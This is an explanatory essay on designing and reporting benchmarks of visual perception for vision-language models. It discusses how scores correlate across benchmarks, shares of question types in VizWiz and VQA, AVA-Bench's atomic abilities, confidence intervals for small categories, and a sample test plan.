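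Counting questions make up 131 of the 164 grounding questions, so the low grounding score mainly reflects counting. The human solvability check may not have worked as intended for these questions. The rules call for simplifying or removing questions that need extensive counting, but one published example asks how many rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. To finish in 60 seconds, a person would have to find and count nearly two matching rings every second. GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. If many of the counting questions are like this, the 27.5% score measures tedious counting more than the kind people find easy.

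None of the 21 ability groups in *HumanSightBench* is specifically about depth, materials or what objects are for, so a model could get every question right and still be unable to tell which of two chairs is closer.

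## Does a narrow mix matter if visual abilities improve together?

A narrow mix of questions matters less for ranking models than for judging how good a single model is. Models that do well on one visual task tend to do well on others, so a test with a few question types can put a varied group of models in roughly the right order. But the test doesn't measure how well they do on the question types it leaves out.

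The strongest defence of narrow benchmarks rests on the tendency of visual abilities to improve together. If the models that count best also follow lines and judge depth best, adding questions about lines and depth costs money and barely changes the leaderboard. This seems close to the truth for text benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that six text benchmarks, taken by 4,576 models, provide about as much independent information as 1.7 unrelated benchmarks would.

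### What a common factor would mean

To find out whether two tests agree, researchers give both to the same models and calculate a correlation:

r = average of [(x − mean of x) / spread of x] × [(y − mean of y) / spread of y]

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two tests, and the spread is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation uses each model's rank on each test instead of its score.

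Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that could explain why many tests correlate. If vision had a common factor, one number per model would predict much of how that model compares with others on every visual test. Counting and line-following could still rely on different mechanisms, because the shared cause could be the model's size, its training data or its skill at following instructions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of language models in which the number of parameters explained about 25% of the variation in the common factor.

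For comparison, height and vocabulary rise together among children aged 3 to 15 because both increase with age. Height would therefore rank these children by vocabulary fairly well. But it wouldn't measure how many words a child knows, and among children of the same age it would be nearly useless even for ranking.

### Perfect agreement, near-zero scores

Suppose that four models take a counting test and a line-following test, with these invented results:

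| Model | Counting | Following lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% |
| B | 55% | 4% |
| C | 70% | 6% |
| D | 85% | 8% |

The correlation is exactly 1, so the counting test alone ranks the models perfectly on both abilities. Yet model D answers 85% of the counting questions correctly and only 8% of the line-following questions. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because the formula subtracts each test's mean and divides by its spread, which removes any difference in average score between the tests.

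### VisFactor

The results of VisFactor, a benchmark made from psychological tests for people, slightly resemble this table. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1976 battery of 72 tests, each linked to one of the factors psychologists use to divide human cognition. They excluded tests that involve drawing or listening and tests that work as plain text, leaving 20 visual subtests with 808 questions across ten factors.

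They also made guessing much less likely to succeed. For a question with five options, a model has to answer yes or no to each option separately and gets credit only if all five answers are right. Flipping a coin for each option would get all five right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Over the whole benchmark, guessing scores 2.9%.

The current version covers 39 models, including several from 2026. The best is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, with 55.9%. University students averaged 78.8% on a sample of the questions. Scores have risen quickly (GPT-5.1, from November 2025, got 30.2%), so newer models may well do better. But the progress is very uneven:

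| Subtest | Students | GPT-5.5 | Best of the 39 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember which number went with which picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan the shortest route on a map | 96.7% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Find a figure hidden in a pattern | 56.7% | 70% | 81.2% |
| Read partly concealed words | 76.7% | 6% | 22% |
| Recognise objects in "snowy" pictures | 75% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Choose a path through a tangle of lines | 55% | 0% | 15.6% |

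A model's total score poorly predicts its scores in the last three rows. GPT-5.5 got none of the 32 path questions right, while GPT-5 mini, with a total of 24.3%, got five right. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on concealed words, although their totals are less than half of GPT-5.5's.

Even the perfect scores for remembering pictures depend on what the pictures show. When Yuan and colleagues used 80 pictures of familiar things, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recalled 85.7% of the numbers, but it recalled 9.5% when they used 80 abstract line patterns.

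VisFactor totals nevertheless correlate strongly with scores on some other benchmarks. The correlation is 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions, and 0.93 with VisualPuzzles. So a model's MMMU-Pro score roughly predicts its rank on VisFactor, but it doesn't predict that the top model would fail every path question.

Part of the agreement with MMMU-Pro may not reflect visual ability. The subtest on logical relationships between categories alone correlates with MMMU-Pro at 0.91, and Yuan and colleagues say it needs very little visual reasoning.

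Other correlations are low or negative: 0.22 with GamiBench (origami tasks), 0.02 with OCRBench v2 (reading text) and −0.49 with MathVista (mathematics with images). Yuan and colleagues treat the last two as a good sign, because a test of basic vision shouldn't correlate with unrelated skills. That reasoning explains a correlation near zero better than one of −0.49, which would mean that models with better visual mathematics tend to have worse basic vision. It seems more likely that the models tested on both benchmarks were an unusual set.

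Single factors can also correlate with other benchmarks quite differently from the total score. Perceptual speed, which VisFactor measures with one subtest on matching identical pictures, correlates at 0.93 with OCRBench v2 and 0.81 with GamiBench.

### Few models and a wide spread

A correlation between two benchmarks can only include models tested on both, and Yuan and colleagues warn that some of their samples are small. If the correlation of 0.81 with MMMU-Pro came from ten models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.95. With the same number of models, the interval for the correlation of −0.49 would include zero. Comparing ten factors with 13 benchmarks also produces 130 correlations, and a few of those would be high by chance.

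Large differences in quality between the models also inflate a correlation. Suppose that a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a part specific to that test. The specific parts are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of G points, then

r = G² / (G² + 25)

On the same tests, G might be 15 in a group of tiny and huge models, which gives a correlation of 0.9. In a group of similar models, G might be 2.5, which gives a correlation of 0.2.

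In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) correlated scores between the many question categories of MMBench, a broad benchmark, separately for the 50 best and the 50 worst models. Most pairs of categories correlated above 0.6 among the worst models, and the correlations were clearly lower among the best. Zhang and colleagues think that weak models improve at everything at once as they acquire the basics, while strong models differ more in what they are good at. They recommend leaving uniformly poor models out of such analyses.

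One visual ability predicts another least well among the top few models on a leaderboard, which are usually the models readers care about. This weakens the argument that a narrow mix of questions is acceptable because visual abilities improve together.

### How much do visual benchmarks overlap?

The best evidence on spatial and perceptual tests comes from *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026), which collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks that developers use for robotics and similar work. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.487, and one component explained 55.2% of the variation in scores.

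The correlations behind that average vary widely. Models rank very similarly on CV-Bench, which includes depth and counting, and EmbSpatial-Bench, which covers spatial relations (a correlation of 0.876). But the correlation between VSI-Bench, which asks about spaces shown in video, and BLINK, the perception benchmark from 2024, is 0.002, so a model's rank on one doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Navasardyan and Davtyan point out that noisy scores can also cause a low correlation.

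The choice of models probably inflates the average as well. The 51 models include nine sizes of InternVL3.5, from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, so they vary widely in quality and are not all independent.

Researchers can estimate each model's general ability, remove its effect and see what agreement is left. Three studies have done this in different ways:

| Tests compared | Models | Average correlation | After removing general ability |
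|---|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 0.487 | 0.250 |
| Document-reading tasks | 45 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Ten factors in VisFactor | 39 | 0.487 | −0.06 |

The second row comes from *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable. The 0.250 is an average that ignores minus signs, which makes it look larger. The −0.06 was calculated after subtracting each model's average over the 20 subtests, which alone would make unrelated scores correlate at about −0.05. Still, all three studies suggest that much of the agreement comes from some models being better in general. Counting unusually well for its overall quality is a weak guide to whether a model also follows lines unusually well.

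The mix of tests can also change how models rank, as it did on TDIUC. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks so that each pair counted once, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places, and GPT-4o rose nine.

### From GQA to VQA and back

GQA has a simpler defence that doesn't depend on correlations. Hudson and Manning aimed GQA at factual, multi-step questions, and a test with a limited purpose only has to represent the abilities within that purpose. This is a good defence, but it also means that a GQA score doesn't measure vision in general.

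Their experiment with training on GQA and testing on VQA also ran in the other direction. These are the results for the network, MAC:

| Training | Tested on VQA | Tested on GQA |
|---|---|---|
| On GQA only | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| On VQA only | 68.3% | 39.8% |

MAC loses about as much accuracy when it trains on GQA and is tested on VQA as it does in the reverse direction. It scores 52.1% on VQA after training on GQA and 39.8% on GQA after training on VQA, which are 16.2 and 14.3 points below the same network trained on the target dataset. The higher score on VQA doesn't show that training on GQA transfers better, because MAC also scores higher on VQA than on GQA when it trains on the dataset it is tested on.

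The 39.8% that the VQA-trained model scored on GQA is also slightly below the 41.1% that a blind network scored after training on GQA. Learning the patterns in GQA's questions and answers helped at least as much as seeing the images after training on VQA. Fine-tuning on the target dataset raised the two transfer scores to 60.5% and 46.5%, still well below the scores from ordinary training.

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They trained four models from 2023 on each of 23 tasks in turn and tested them on 29 tasks. One general factor dominated the results. In a separate analysis of the question-answering tasks, GQA and VQA v2 fell into the same group, while questions that need outside knowledge formed a second group and questions that involve reading text a third. Reporting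 both GQA and VQA v2 therefore gives less breadth than reporting one of them with a text-reading test. Some of the similarity between tasks may come from answer length rather than shared abilities, because Tiong and colleagues also found that training carries over best between tasks with answers of similar length.

### Rank and level

How well a narrow test ranks models on other abilities depends on how strongly the scores correlate. If scores on two tests jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, both tests put a pair of models in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 80% of pairs for a correlation of 0.81, about two-thirds for 0.487, and 58% for 0.25, which is not much better than chance. A large lead on a narrow test is therefore decent evidence that a model is better in general, at least in a varied group, but a small lead between two similar models is very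 weak evidence about abilities the test leaves out.

Claims about how well models perform need much more evidence than claims about how they rank. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the 18 benchmarks they studied could lose half of their questions with almost no change in the ranking, but that predicting the models' scores took over 90% of the questions. Part of the difference is due to their somewhat stricter standard for predicting scores. Two pointing tests, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, both ask a model to mark a location in an image. They rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.86, but the average score is 42.3 on Where2Place and 29.9 on RefSpatial-Bench.

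Once enough models have been measured on several benchmarks, a model's score on one can be predicted from its scores on the others, but only roughly. Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. The predictions explained 73% of the variation on Where2Place, the most predictable benchmark, and 38% on BLINK, with a typical error of about ten points on both. The relationship between abilities can also change with the next model, as it did when GPT-6 Astra improved far more at following lines than at counting on HumanSightBench.

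Choosing questions only for their value in ranking models makes the problem worse. A question that every model fails doesn't help rank them, so this kind of selection discards it. To avoid this, *DatBench* reserves up to 20% of each subset for valid questions that none of its tested models could answer. Without such a reserve, a similar method would drop every path question from VisFactor if all the models failed them, and the ranking would stay the same.

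## How should a test of visual perception be built and reported?

Designers of a visual perception test should first decide what claim its scores have to support, because the claim determines which questions belong in the test. If the claim is that a model can answer most of the questions blind people ask about their photographs, the test questions should resemble theirs, in roughly the same proportions. A claim that a model has no serious gaps in basic perception requires enough questions on every basic ability, even those people rarely ask about.

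### What people ask when they need an answer

The best-known collection of real questions is VizWiz, described in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018). The questions come from a phone app that let blind people photograph something, record a spoken question about it and receive an answer. After removing private material and recordings of fewer than two words, the researchers kept about 31,000 questions and had ten sighted workers answer each one.

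The most common question is "What is this?" Only 4.80% of the questions have a yes/no answer and 1.69% have a numeric answer, compared with 38% and 12% in VQA v1. The workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable, often because the photograph was blurred or missed the object. Unanswerable questions are rare in VQA, whose question writers could see the picture.

Networks trained on VQA v2 scored about 14% on VizWiz, and about 47% after further training on VizWiz. People scored 75%. The 14% is weak evidence of bad vision because the networks could only give the 3,000 most common VQA v2 answers, which include just 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers.

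Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, compared the two datasets directly. Five workers looked at each of about 27,000 answerable questions and marked which of four skills it required:

| Skill | VizWiz | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 93.25% | 97.91% |
| Reading text | 45.33% | 5.72% |
| Recognising colours | 22.06% | 16.7% |
| Counting | 1.49% | 16.56% |

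The counting figure for VQA v2 is probably too high, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately included 834 questions of each answer type, and the 834 number questions alone make up 16.6% of their VQA v2 sample. The earlier estimate of a tenth or a little more is safer. Even so, counting is at least six times as common in VQA v2 as in VizWiz, and reading is about eight times as common in VizWiz as in VQA v2.

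None of the four skills is spatial, but a newer study includes spatial questions. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Of the participants' 549 answerable questions, 28% were about text or graphics, 22% asked what something was, and 4% (21 questions) asked where something was.

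Other users also seem to ask mostly about objects and text. In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) sorted 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Microsoft Copilot in 2024. Recognition came up 25 times as often as spatial awareness, and reading text 15 times as often. The published counts add up to fewer than the number of conversations, so these ratios are more reliable than percentages. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) found that most questions on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, require reading text. Many of those were homework problems, and the site's users probably work mainly in science and technology, so they are not typical of users in general.

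The questions people ask are an imperfect guide to what a test should contain, because people may avoid questions they expect an app to get wrong, and a rare question can matter a lot. In the diary study, GPT-4o made mistakes in about a third of its answers about location, which is a serious problem for someone who has dropped their headphones and can't see them.

### What a list of abilities contains

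*AVA-Bench* takes the other approach, starting from a list. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *AVA-Bench*, test 14 "atomic visual abilities" separately:

- locating an object, judging relative position, judging orientation, estimating distance, and telling which of two objects is closer
- counting
- recognising objects, species and other fine-grained categories, scenes, actions, text, colours, textures and emotions

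If all 14 had equal weight, reading text would make up 7% of the test, although nearly half of the answerable VizWiz questions require it. Position, orientation and depth would together make up 36%, while 4% of the diary questions were about location. Either mix is reasonable, depending on whether the test is meant to cover all 14 evenly or to reflect what people ask.

A test's list of visual skills depends on the sources its makers use. Mai and colleagues took candidate skills from benchmarks for image generators and from GPT-4's summaries of the skills that VQA v2, GQA and similar datasets require. Some gaps in the older datasets therefore carry over, and their list has no entry for following a line, matching shapes or working out what an object is for. VisFactor started from psychological tests and has a quite different list.

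Mai and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on mixed questions. A model that sees well may still answer wrongly because the test questions differ from those it was trained on. A wrong answer also doesn't show which of several abilities the model lacks. Their example is the question of how many yellow dogs are to the left of a stop sign and facing backward. A model that fails it might be bad at colour, orientation, position or counting, or only at finding the sign.

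Mai and colleagues deal with the mismatch between training and test questions by using the same kinds of question in both for each ability. To separate the abilities, they draw boxes on the image. For example, a question about the distance to a car comes with a box around the car, so the model doesn't have to find it first. The benchmark has about 218,000 image–question pairs from 26 datasets. For counting, they balanced the number of examples of each count, up to 40, so that a model would gain little by favouring one number.

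AVA-Bench tests image encoders rather than whole vision-language models. Each encoder stays fixed while a small language model learns to answer from the encoder's output. The scores therefore show what visual information a language model can learn to use, which may be more than a finished product uses.

All the encoders judged relative position well when they were given the boxes. Without the boxes, their scores spread out, and they ranked much as they did on locating objects. The low-scoring encoders probably couldn't find the objects, but anyone who saw only the results without boxes might have concluded that they couldn't tell left from right.

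Encoders trained on images with text had the best average ranks, but DINOv2, which learned from images alone, matched or beat them on object location, distance and orientation. It did much worse on reading text. Nearly every encoder was among the best on at least one ability. All of them did well on texture, relative depth and object recognition, so a test limited to those abilities would hardly have distinguished them.

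Mai and colleagues conclude that failures on mixed questions usually come from one or two weak abilities rather than poor vision in general. The box experiment supports this for position, but they didn't trace the errors of finished vision-language models, so the general claim is still a hypothesis. Some failures also happen after the encoder. A simple classifier identified fine-grained categories from DINOv2's vectors with 66.3% accuracy, but with only 25.67% accuracy after the vectors passed through the layer that connects them to the language model.

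### What benchmark makers often skip

Choosing the questions is only part of the work. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recorded how often the makers took other basic steps:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Compare the results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Include a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
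| Choose items only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Choose items partly for that reason | 27.0% |

These figures are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers text and image benchmarks together, so the shares for vision may differ. For example, human baselines are somewhat more common among the visual question answering benchmarks that Kang and colleagues examined.

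Several of the eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues apply directly to tests of vision. Designers should say what their definition of an ability leaves out and score the ability's parts separately. "Spatial reasoning", for example, could mean telling left from right or estimating a distance in metres. Designers should also check whether a model fails because of the answer format, and read its mistakes to see whether they are errors of vision.

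Another recommendation is to keep some questions private. COCO's photographs have been public for more than a decade, so models may already have been trained on the pictures in a new test that uses them. New photographs cost more, but they avoid this problem at least until the test becomes public.

### How many questions are enough?

A test with n independent questions and a share p of correct answers has a standard error of

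√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the 131 counting questions in HumanSightBench. The standard error is 3.9 points, so the interval runs from about 20% to 35%. That is precise enough to say that the model did badly on these questions, but too imprecise to rank it against a model with 32%.

Ten questions say almost nothing. If a model gets three of ten right, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. (This uses the Wilson formula, which works better for small samples. The simple formula gives a margin of zero when a model gets everything right, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100% for ten out of ten.)

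Small categories are common in published results. *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people posted with photographs on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, has 252 questions in 12 categories. In the smallest category, every model's score is a multiple of one-seventh, so the category presumably has seven questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14.3% there and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57.1%, a difference of three questions.

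The margin of error shrinks slowly as a test grows. For a score near 50%, it is about 20 points with 25 questions, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Questions about the same photograph add less information than questions about different photographs, because whatever makes a photograph difficult affects every question about it.

Comparing models question by question makes better use of the same data. Suppose that model A answers 122 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 106, a lead of 8 points. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the interval for the lead runs from about −2 to 18 points, so B might be better. But suppose we also know that only A was right on 30 questions and only B on 14. The standard error of the lead is then

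√(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 200) / 200 = 3.3 points

and the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, which makes A's lead fairly convincing. Benchmark makers should therefore publish each model's answers to the individual questions as well as its totals.

### A small test plan

Take the claim that a model can answer blind people's questions about things in their homes. A test of 1,200 questions could cover six abilities, with 200 questions each:

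| Ability | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | Large print on a flat box | Small print on a curved bottle |
| Recognising objects | A mug | One of several similar tins |
| Recognising colours | Red or blue in daylight | Navy or black in dim light |
| Counting | 1 to 4 objects | 21 to 40 objects |
| Locating objects | A chair in an empty room | Keys on a crowded shelf |
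| Noticing that the photograph lacks the answer | A finger covers the lens | The expiry date is just outside the frame |

The range of difficulty matters as much as the list. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two reading aids recognised every word in flat printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A reading test made only from magazine pages would not have revealed this weakness.

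A test of 1,200 answerable questions sampled in proportion to use would include about 18 on counting at the VizWiz rate, and about 46 on location at the diary study's rate. Giving each ability 200 questions instead keeps the margin of error on each score at about seven percentage points or less. The designers can then weight the scores by real use.

They should then run a blind baseline with the strongest language model they can find. A well-designed test keeps the baseline's score low. The counting questions could have 50 items in each of four ranges (1 to 4, 5 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 40), with the counts within each range about equally common. A model that always answers "2" would then get 12 or 13 of the 200 right. For the last ability, each question could come with a pair of photographs, as in VQA v2, only one of which contains the answer. A model that always refuses to answer would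 then score 50%.

The human baseline should use the same photographs that the models see and a stated time limit. Screening questions with people first, as HumanSightBench did, helps to remove unfair ones. But if the test keeps only questions that three adults all answered correctly, those adults will score 100%, so different people should provide the baseline.

A report on one model might look like this, with invented results:

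| Ability | Blind baseline | People | Model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 2% | 96% | 82% | 76–87% |
| Recognising objects | 4% | 97% | 90% | 85–93% |
| Recognising colours | 10% | 93% | 87% | 82–91% |
| Counting | 6% | 95% | 61% | 54–67% |
| Locating objects | 25% | 98% | 70% | 63–76% |
| Noticing a missing answer | 50% | 94% | 68% | 61–74% |

The report should also break down the counting score by the number of objects. An overall score of 61% could mean 96% for one to four objects, 76% for five to ten, 48% for 11 to 20 and 24% for 21 to 40. With 50 questions in each range, the confidence intervals are wide (14% to 37% for the largest counts), but they still show that the model can count a few objects and is unreliable when there are more than 20.

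A report doesn't need a single total, but if it gives one, it should state the weights. Mean-per-type accuracy, which weights all abilities equally, would be 76%. If 40% of users' questions were about text, 30% about objects, 15% about colours, 10% about something missing from the photograph, 4% about location and 1% about counting, weighting by those shares would give 83%. This second figure estimates how often users would get a correct answer, provided that the test questions for each ability are as hard as the ones users ask.

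### Costs and compromises

Labelling questions by skill is fairly cheap. Zeng and colleagues paid for about 719 hours of work at an average of $7.53 an hour, which comes to roughly $5,400, or 20 cents per question. Finding good questions takes much more effort. The 252 questions in *NoteVQA* came from 5.24 million posts. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) introduces *HAERAE-Vision*, a benchmark of 653 questions selected from 86,000 in Korean online communities. After so much filtering, the questions are real but no longer a representative sample of what people ask.

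Real questions are also often vague. When *HAERAE-Vision* rewrote its questions to be explicit, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, so part of the original difficulty lay in guessing what the user meant. A test of perception should use the explicit versions, but a test of how useful an assistant is should keep the vague ones, since an assistant has to cope with them. Even a clear image doesn't determine what counts as a full answer. Zeng and colleagues found that ambiguity was one reason people disagreed in 71% of the VizWiz reading questions that drew differing answers, perhaps because nobody had told them how much of a label to read out.

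Questions that test one ability at a time make failures easier to explain, but they differ from what people ask. Users don't draw a red box around a pill bottle before asking about the dose, and Ye and colleagues found that 74% of the Copilot conversations required more than one ability. Scores on separate abilities also aren't enough to predict accuracy on a task that combines them. A model with 90% accuracy on each of three abilities would succeed on 73% of tasks that need all three if its errors were independent, but the actual rate might be higher or lower.

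Many realistic tasks hardly test vision. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 Copilot conversations and judged that only about 60 needed an image. Other common tasks end in a piece of writing. Knowledge and writing were the most frequent pair of abilities, combined in 8.4% of conversations but in under 2% of the 866 benchmark tasks that Ye and colleagues examined. A perception test can reasonably leave such tasks out if its makers don't present the score as a measure of general usefulness.

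Designers with enough money can include both kinds of question about the same photographs. One version would ask for the dose on a label marked with a box, and the other would ask for the same dose without the box. If a model fails only without the box, it probably has trouble finding the label. If it fails both versions, it is more likely to have trouble reading.
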